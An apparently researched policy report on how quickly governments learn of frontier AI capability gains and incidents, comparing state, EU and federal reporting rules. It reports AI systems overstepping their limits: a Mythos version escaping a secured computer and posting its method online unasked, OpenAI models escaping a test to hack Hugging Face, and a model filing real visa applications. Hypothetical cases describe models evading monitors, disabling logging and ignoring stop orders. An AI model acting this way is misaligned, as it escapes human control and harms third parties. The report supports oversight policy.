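Anthropic knew early that Mythos was unusually capable, but it acknowledged that it had not been aware of the level of risk early versions posed when it first let staff use the model. In one test, a researcher had a simulated user ask an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions.

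OpenAI's best-documented surprise came in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August, reports that tests of Astra, an unreleased model, had shown significant advances "over the past few days". The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

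OpenAI announced its conclusion within about a day of reaching it, so almost all of the remaining uncertainty is about the period before that conclusion. OpenAI did not say when staff first used Astra or how long the model had had these abilities. It wrote that it "will work with" government agencies to test the model, which suggests that official testing had not started. If no official had heard privately, the government learned of the gain from the public announcement.

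In July, after some of OpenAI's earlier models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, several outside safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have already reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Astra had played no part in the hack. The experts were judging from one event, while OpenAI had its own test results, and neither settles whether the models had reached Critical. But OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools, so staff could have missed signs of what the models could do. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

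How soon a company recognises a gain also depends on what proof it requires. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability. Anthropic, by contrast, concluded that Mythos was below its threshold for research ability, even though the model did too well on automated research tests for them to confirm this. The threshold was roughly the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic reached its conclusion mainly because staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing them. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the supporting software.

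That judgement may well have been correct, and Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in it than in its judgement of any earlier model. But the judgement rested on impressions that outsiders could not check. Anthropic's approach will raise fewer false alarms than OpenAI's, but it also means a real gain can be treated as doubtful for longer.

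## Deadlines for reporting incidents

Once a developer knows what its model can do, the law determines whether it has to tell a government and how soon. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with deadlines for reporting incidents. The European Union also requires developers to report incidents, but its deadlines are set out in a voluntary code. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days.

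### The three state laws

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March. The law firm Wilson Sonsini dates the signing of Illinois's law to 6 July. The New York and Illinois incident rules take effect on 1 January 2027, so of the three states, only California has incident rules that bind developers today. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

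SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every frontier developer, defined as anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, to report incidents. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, can be fined for failing to report. The official form must ask whether the incident involved internal use, so the duty also covers models that nobody outside the company can use.

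The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same thresholds. All three laws also define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of these events:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
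- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that results from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that a developer must report when nobody has been harmed.

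In California, a developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The fine is at most $1 million per violation.

In New York, developers report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which is unlikely to exclude any major developer.

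Illinois has the same fines and also allows 72 hours, but the developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The 72 hours start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A New York developer might argue that the "or" in that state's rule lets it wait until it has formally determined that an incident occurred, but the Illinois rule does not allow that argument. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028, but the Act applies that date only to published safety frameworks and outside audits.

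All three states give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January, a company that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline, but California's office may still have to wait 15 days unless New York or Illinois shares the information.

### The European rules

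Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must tell the AI Office, part of the European Commission, about serious incidents (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). They must report without undue delay, but the Act doesn't specify a number of days. It presumes systemic risk if a model was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

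The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines for reporting incidents. It is part of a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's systems. They have ten days to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and it must report reasonably suspected links as well as established ones.

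Google and OpenAI agreed to the code but Meta refused, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still report incidents under the Act, but the code's fixed deadlines don't apply to it. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the state fines.

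### What the deadlines would hide

Multiplying each deadline by the progress multiplier gives the ordinary progress that a developer could make before its report is due.

| Deadline | Where it applies | Days hidden at 1 | At 3 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, New York, Illinois: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 days | EU code: disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | 6 | 20 |
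| 72 hours | New York, Illinois: other critical safety incidents | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 5 days | EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 10 days | EU code: death | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 15 days | California: other critical safety incidents; EU code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 | 45 | 150 |

If AI progress is about twice as fast as normal, which is roughly today's pace, governments could miss only a month of normal progress under even the longest deadline, 15 days. If progress were ten times as fast as normal, they could miss five months under California's 15-day deadline. California could reduce that to one month by adopting New York's 72-hour deadline.

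That saving applies only to events that a developer has to report. A capability gain that isn't an incident goes unreported until the next quarterly summary of internal risks, if the developer mentions it there at all. If such gains come at random points in a quarter, they occur 45 days before it ends on average. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to three would not get them reported any sooner. If California required developers to report them within the current 15 days, it would learn of them 30 days sooner on average, which is equivalent to 300 days of ordinary progress at a multiplier of 10.

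### Three invented cases

Suppose a model inside a company suddenly starts to do a year's worth of AI research in a month. It obeys its instructions, deceives nobody and harms nobody. The developer would not have to file an incident report in California, New York, Illinois or the EU, because every category of reportable incident requires either harm or misbehaviour.

California's legislators seem to have wanted to hear about such a model. They wrote in SB 53's opening findings that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. New York's legislators copied most of that sentence. But neither law's definition of an incident includes the emergence of a capability, and a court would have to read the definition very broadly to cover it.

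Suppose that at another company, a model evades its monitors during a test and causes no harm. If the staff designed the test to see whether the model would do this, the three state laws exclude the episode. If they were testing something else, such as its coding, and the model secretly switched off the logging, the developer may have to report it. The developer must decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and companies could reasonably reach different conclusions about similar episodes.

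A real episode shows how narrow the category is. An early version of Mythos broke out of a secured computer, but a simulated user had asked it to, so the exclusion for tests probably applies. The model also posted its method online without being asked, but it did so openly, and the definition requires deception.

Under the EU code, the model that switched off its logging has caused at most a near miss, defined as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses don't trigger a report and appear only as background data in reports on actual incidents. If the model had also copied its weights to an outside server, the company would have five days to report a cybersecurity breach.

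Suppose, as a last case, that a model running warehouse machinery ignores an order to stop and breaks a worker's leg. This looks like a loss of control that causes bodily injury, so the developer must report it within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. If the machinery is still moving, the developer has 24 hours in all three states. Under the EU code, the deadline is 15 days if the injury counts as serious harm to health.

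If a chatbot instead gives bad medical advice and a patient falls seriously ill, the developer probably does not have to report the incident to the three states, because it never lost control of the model. It must, however, report the incident under the EU code, which also counts harm that a model causes indirectly. The European rules cover injuries more broadly, while the American laws can cover some deception that does no harm.

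*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that also falls outside the American categories. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody was hurt, and the department processed none of the applications. Anthropic told the government anyway, as it had done with Mythos. Voluntary reports like these cover part of the gap as long as companies are willing to make them.

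### How the triggers narrowed

Earlier versions of the state laws would have covered more incidents. The law firm Willkie (2025) described a New York bill under which an incident also counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not any harm followed. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the bill already had the 72-hour deadline. Its fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators kept the deadline but narrowed the definition of a reportable incident and cut the fines by 90%. Even the earlier bill covered only listed kinds of incident, so a model that simply became better at research would probably not have counted.

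California's legislators made a similar change. Their amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a State Assembly analysis.

Injury is a very late sign of what a model can do, but there is a good reason to base a reporting trigger on it. A company can usually tell that somebody has been injured, whereas it may argue for weeks about whether a model's research ability has really jumped. Anthropic's tests, for example, could not settle whether Mythos had passed the company's research threshold. A law that required companies to report capability gains would need a measurement that they could not easily dispute.

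### The clock starts at discovery

All of these deadlines start when the developer learns something. Suppose that models at two companies deceive their developers on 1 March, in the same reportable way. One company monitors its models closely, discovers the deception the next day and must tell California by 17 March. The other keeps poor records and finds out on 1 June. Its California deadline is 16 June, 107 days after the deception. Under New York's rule, the deadline would be 4 June, 95 days after. The twelve-day difference between the states' deadlines adds much less delay than the three months the company took to notice.

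Developers may be slow to discover incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, other developers soon identified similar incidents of their own that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. They looked only after a rival's incident became public.

The rules could even reward a company for not looking for incidents, since it cannot miss the deadline for reporting one it doesn't know about. The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois stops a company from delaying once it has the facts, but does not require it to gather them. The states' one indirect remedy is that large developers must publish a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, and face fines if they break it. A company that promised to monitor all internal use and then didn't could be fined, but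 each company decides what to promise. Illinois will not require a framework until 2028.

The EU code goes further and commits companies to search for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report problems. These measures should help companies recognize incidents sooner when a model is on the market. They will help much less with a model that only the company's own staff use, because hardly anyone outside can see it go wrong.

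### Settling what counts as an incident

Defining what must be reported can take a long time, as an American law on cyberattacks shows. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which gives organisations that run essential services 72 hours to report a serious cyberattack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Congress set these deadlines but left CISA to decide which organisations and attacks the law would cover. The duty to report could not begin until CISA had made a final rule.

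CISA published its proposal in April 2024, two years later. An attack would count if, for example, it caused a substantial loss of access to an organisation's systems or seriously affected the safety of its operations. The Act allowed another 18 months for the final rule, until October 2025. CISA missed that date and moved its target to May 2026, so the 72-hour deadline applied to nobody for more than four years after the Act.

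The state AI laws avoid this wait because legislators put the definition in the statute. SB 53 took effect three months after its enactment. But companies must then apply phrases that nobody has yet interpreted. None of the three laws defines "loss of control", for example, or gives a measure for "materially increased" risk. The European rules have the same weakness. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, and the Commission's draft guidance of 2025 covers high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models.

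Revising the definitions will also take time. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in a yearly report, starting in 2028. Illinois's agency must do so by 2029.

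Federal officials took up the same problem in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Immediate disclosure is faster than any deadline in the table requires, but developers cannot comply consistently until someone defines "incident".

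A federal definition could eventually replace the state ones in practice. All three laws let a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as at least equivalent, and Illinois also requires that the standard include outside audits. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports when the federal authorities did. California's law doesn't require copies, so its emergency office might learn of an incident only if federal officials passed the report on.

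### Whether developers need more time

Developers have a reasonable case for longer deadlines. People who write a report within hours of an incident often get the cause wrong, and officials who receive many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one. Anthropic's staff at first overestimated several of Mythos's research contributions. If they had been required to report capability gains within 72 hours, they might have passed that mistake on to the government. With a broad trigger and a short deadline, a regulator could receive dozens of reports about a single model like Mythos, written before the developer fully understood the incidents.

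Existing rules already let a developer send a short notice first and the details later. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The developer can amend its report afterwards. The EU code lets a company submit its root-cause analysis later and, if it doesn't yet have some of the other facts, say so in the report.

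A longer deadline, then, mainly gives developers time to decide whether an event qualifies. New York and Illinois address this by requiring a report once the developer reasonably believes that it does, before the developer is certain. False alarms are also easier to manage in AI than in cybersecurity. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations, while the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between five and 15 companies, few enough for an official to telephone in a day. California's extra twelve days are therefore hard to justify for a first notice.

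Officials may not be able to understand an incident from a one-paragraph notice, and they may then wait weeks for more detail. The EU code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. A company could therefore report a breach on the fifth day and send nothing more until the 33rd. By then, at a multiplier of 10, officials could have missed 330 days of ordinary progress. The three states set no deadline for the details, and a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one.

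## Scheduled reports and government access before release

Large developers must file some reports on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has gone wrong. California requires a summary of internal risks every three months, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union requires notice when a model passes a computing threshold. The US federal government relies mostly on companies agreeing to show it their models before release.

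### The quarterly summaries

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. It files the summary through the online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's RAISE Act creates nearly the same duty.

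The word "any" weakens the rule because a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and neither law fixes a date by which it must assess a new model. The timing depends mainly on what the company promised in its published safety framework. The summary also concerns catastrophic risk rather than capability, so a company that believes its much better research model is safe could report that the risk is unchanged and say little about the gain.

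Three months is only the default interval. In California a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires that state's office to agree to the change.

If a gain is equally likely to come on any day of a 90-day cycle, the average wait for the end of the cycle is

$$\bar{W} = \frac{1}{90}\int_0^{90} (90 - t)\,dt = 45 \text{ days}$$

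and the longest is 90. Drafting adds to this. If staff take 20 days to write the summary after the quarter ends, the average rises to 65 days and the longest to 110. The table leaves drafting out and shows what other schedules would mean, with every figure in days.

| Reporting interval | Average wait | Longest wait | Progress hidden by the average wait, at a multiplier of 2 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
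| 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 90 | 45 | 90 | 90 | 450 |
| 180 | 90 | 180 | 180 | 900 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have each disclosed information about a model sooner than the quarterly rule would have required. If Anthropic reports by calendar quarter, its first summary after staff began using Mythos was due on 31 March 2026, 35 days after that use began. Senior federal officials had heard about the model by 29 March at the latest. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might have reached its Critical level for hacking, 54 days before the end of that quarter. The rule therefore matters most for a company that would rather keep quiet, but that company would also choose the assessments and write the summary.

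California's bill originally required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments for internal models. Amendments removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the confidential summaries replaced it.

A summary may also reach the wrong officials. New York's law expressly lets officials pass the internal-use summaries to other agencies. Kwon and Casper read both state laws as allowing officials to share reports this way, but the text of SB 53 in the AGORA database mentions sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees. California's emergency office might decide that it can share a worrying summary with federal officials, but the law doesn't clearly authorize it to.

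### New York's register of developers

From January, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must list the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of a model or the information changes. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a business with revenue above $500 million.

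The statement does not have to name any models. Officials could use it to find out whom to call if an engineer had just tipped them off, but regulators already know who the leading developers are.

The rulemaking power of New York's office could matter more. The office may add reporting requirements where it finds that they would help safety and transparency. Without waiting for the legislature, it could plausibly require developers to give notice when their best internal model improves sharply. A company might challenge such a rule in court, since the legislature tied urgent reporting to incidents. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power.

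### Trust but verify

California's approach is called "trust but verify", a phrase from an expert report that the governor commissioned before SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a study by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), explains that companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

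So far the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of checking the summaries in either state. The closest thing is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The ban discourages outright lies but does little about summaries that are accurate but vague.

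The Carnegie study defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Evidence that accumulates over several quarters can improve the next law but does little to help governments notice a takeoff that lasts one quarter.

### Europe's notice and model reports

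The EU's AI Act requires notice earlier in a model's life than any American rule now in force. A provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, or after learning that it will. If a model needs $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the Act's threshold, spread evenly over 90 days, it passes the threshold on day 9. The notice is then due by day 23 at the latest, 67 days before training ends.

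The notice shows that a large model exists but not how capable it will be. Leading developers pass the threshold with every major model, so a notice from one of them is routine. If a company gets a large gain by post-training a model it has already declared, it would probably not have to file a new notice.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice also write Model Reports, which contain detailed test results and describe what a model can do. They must update a report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains access to new tools or more computing power while running. This requirement comes closer than any American rule to a duty to report a capability gain. But the company decides whether a change is material, and it doesn't have to write the report until it places the model on the market.

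It is unclear whether a model that never leaves the company can be "on the market". Kwon and Casper cite a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes a provider's own use, so on this reading most internal models that do real work would be covered. Yet the same paper concludes that for purely internal systems, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, a general description of its procedures, because Model Reports depend on placing a model on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a company that wants to disclose little can adopt the narrower reading.

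A developer might also claim an exemption for systems that serve only scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think using AI to build commercial models should not qualify, and they are probably right, since the purpose is to make a product.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, test their models, restrict sales and impose fines. Restricting sales would not deter a company that never meant to sell the model. The power to demand documents is more useful because the Commission can combine it with the two-week notice. Officials who know that a company started a large training run in March can ask in June what it produced.

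### Three gaps, and what the statutes say

Kwon and Casper found three weaknesses in both the American and European rules. The rules are unclear about which internal uses they cover. They tie assessments to set dates or events, although internal systems change constantly. And officials' powers to request information help only when officials already know what to ask for. The legal texts support most of this, but the gaps differ slightly from the paper's description.

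The paper's main criticism of the state laws' coverage is that neither defines "extensively". Both require a developer's framework to explain how it reviews its assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The word appears only in that requirement. The duty to send quarterly summaries covers risks from any internal use, so a company cannot avoid it by calling its use light, though it is unclear whether testing a half-trained model counts as use at all. The gap in the state laws is therefore narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill that Congress has not passed, has a wide gap. It forbids developers to deploy a model without complying, but defines deployment as letting the model out of the developer's custody, so the ban does not cover internal use.

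The second gap is worse than the paper suggests. Kwon and Casper describe a hybrid system in which companies report every quarter and also set their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure. In both statutes, however, those criteria apply to the public transparency report, which a developer must publish only when it makes a model available to others. A company can therefore make what it considers a substantial change to an internal model without having to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary.

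The phrase "written updates, as appropriate", which appears in both laws in the sentence about quarterly summaries, might soften this. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, takes it to mean that developers must update the summaries. It could equally refer to updating the reporting schedule, which is mentioned just before it. Even on Wiley's reading, the company would presumably judge when an update is appropriate.

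The paper's third point, about information powers, is partly that they can be circular. To demand documents from a company, a regulator may first have to show that the law covers it, and the facts that would show this are in the documents. This is a small obstacle with today's leading developers, because everyone knows who they are. But officials don't know that a particular model finished training last week and does research unusually well. A regulator could get round that by regularly asking each company for its best internal scores. The Commission has the power to ask for them. The California and New York laws give their offices no express power to demand test results, so officials there could have difficulty getting the scores even if they knew to ask.

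### The federal route

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed companies developing the most powerful models to report to the federal government on their training and the results of their safety tests. The duty covered planned and ongoing training, so it did not depend on a model's release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* presents the revocation as a turn towards lighter regulation.

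The US government kept some access through agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let NIST, which includes CAISI, examine major new models before and after release. The agreements did not include every leading developer or require anyone to publish the results.

Mythos brought the White House back to the subject. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily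 give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with "other trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used another kind of compulsion, placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the controls ended public access to the models. On 24 June, Hale's (2026) *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* described White House pressure on Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing.

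Two days after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned to open the model to everyone but said officials had asked it not to. It had shown them its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, but did not say how far in advance. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited one, according to Axios as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

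Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, noted that officials would not disclose who had seen it. In September, a coalition from the left and the right called for its publication. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still found no public version and no answer about which models it covers.

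### A model with no release date

The order's access period counts back from the day a developer plans to share a model with partners. Mythos went to partners on 7 April, so the full 30 days would have begun on 8 March, only twelve days after staff started using it. But if a company uses a model internally for five months before sharing it, officials who get the full 30 days first see it after about 120 days. At a progress multiplier of 2, the company would make 240 days of ordinary progress before officials saw the model, and at 10, more than three years. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a company could offer a week and still be taking part.

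If a developer plans no release, the period of government access before release never starts. The order does let a company ask whether a model "under development" meets the NSA's standard, but doesn't require it to ask. That provision doesn't mention release, so a cooperative developer could show officials a purely internal model as early as it liked.

Even then, the test would miss some important gains because it measures only hacking. A model that did a year's AI research in a month would not become a covered frontier model if it were no better than its predecessor at breaking into computers. The Congressional Research Service warns of similar gaps if major developers stay out, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

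### Oversight, or licensing without law

On a milder view, the federal system works much as voluntary oversight should. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the system as light-touch by international standards and as a continuation of the Biden administration's 2023 agreements with developers, now directed at cybersecurity. They note that the order doesn't penalize companies for staying out, although those that do might find it harder to win government contracts. The launch of GPT-5.6 fits this view fairly well, since officials learned about the model in advance, asked for caution, and let the launch go ahead within two weeks.

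The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of Trump, calls the same events a licensing system that Congress has not explicitly authorized. It argues that after the controls on Anthropic, no company could safely treat a government request as optional. It also warns that an administration could use secret rules to reward friends, for example by giving one political party's committee early access before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

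Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written soon after the order, gives a different reason for companies to cooperate. The order never defines a "trusted partner" or limits how long a model may stay with such partners. Large developers could therefore help decide who gets the best models, and might prefer that to an open market. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

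"Without law" is too strong for Anthropic's case, since export controls are based on statute, even if Congress did not have language models in mind. The phrase fits the GPT-5.6 request better, because no published rule covered it. OpenAI complied, and outsiders cannot tell how voluntary that was. The critics are also right that a secret framework leaves Congress and the courts little to examine.

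How companies respond matters more for the detection delay than the legal label does. Pressure on releases gives officials an early look at models that companies want to sell, but officials who dislike what they see may hold up the launch. A company that can earn as much by using a model for its own research therefore has a reason to keep it internal for longer, since the order imposes no requirements on it there. There is no evidence yet that any company has done this.

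The secrecy could also slow other governments down. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. UK AISI tests new models before release because developers agree to it. If the framework does restrict sharing, British officials might have to wait for Washington's permission.

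## The Hugging Face incident of 2026: who knew what, and when

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Companies, reporters and officials have since published enough dates to measure each part of the detection delay in a real case, although many of the dates come from OpenAI.

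### From the first signs to the lawsuit

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models in training reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team, at about that time |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to the hacking test and let it continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Staff find that models have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders |
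| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI system | The public and law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own models | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account | Everyone |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Everyone |

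OpenAI missed three chances to act before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not grasp the significance of what another team had seen in late May. Staff restarted the hacking tests on 7 July after fixing the problems they had found. The company now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

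Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI's technical report says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in the hacking tests, and on 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had left behind. When they called Hugging Face again, its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

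The two sides in the later lawsuit give different accounts of how OpenAI learned of the activity. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering it. California's lawyers write that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The technical report partly supports both versions, since OpenAI's alert started the investigation but Hugging Face's evidence helped confirm the connection.

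### Who told the government

Officials first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July. That was at most five days after the attack began and four days before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) identified the agency as the FBI, citing a person familiar with the matter. The FBI declined to comment. It could have learned that an AI system had attacked a company, but not whose system it was.

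The earliest dated evidence that a federal official knew of OpenAI's role is from 23 July. That day a White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). It is unclear who briefed him or when. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which gives no date for those communications.

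Members of Congress asked OpenAI on 10 August whether it had shared information about the incident with any government agency. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the company's reply named none. The date of any private warning is therefore unknown, but it makes little difference to the delay, because OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. Officials could have learned of it only about a day before the public.

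### Where the time went

The length of the delay depends on whether it is measured from 26 May, when models first reached the internet without permission, or from 11 July, when the break-in began.

| Part | Period | Days, counting from 11 July | Days, counting from 26 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 9 | 55 |
| Waiting | None, because OpenAI did not wait for a duty to report | 0 | 0 |
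| Filing | 20–21 July | 1 | 1 |
| Understanding | 21 July–26 August | 36 | 36 |
| Total | | 46 | 92 |

At a progress multiplier of 2, the shorter total hides about three months of ordinary progress. At 10, it hides about fifteen months.

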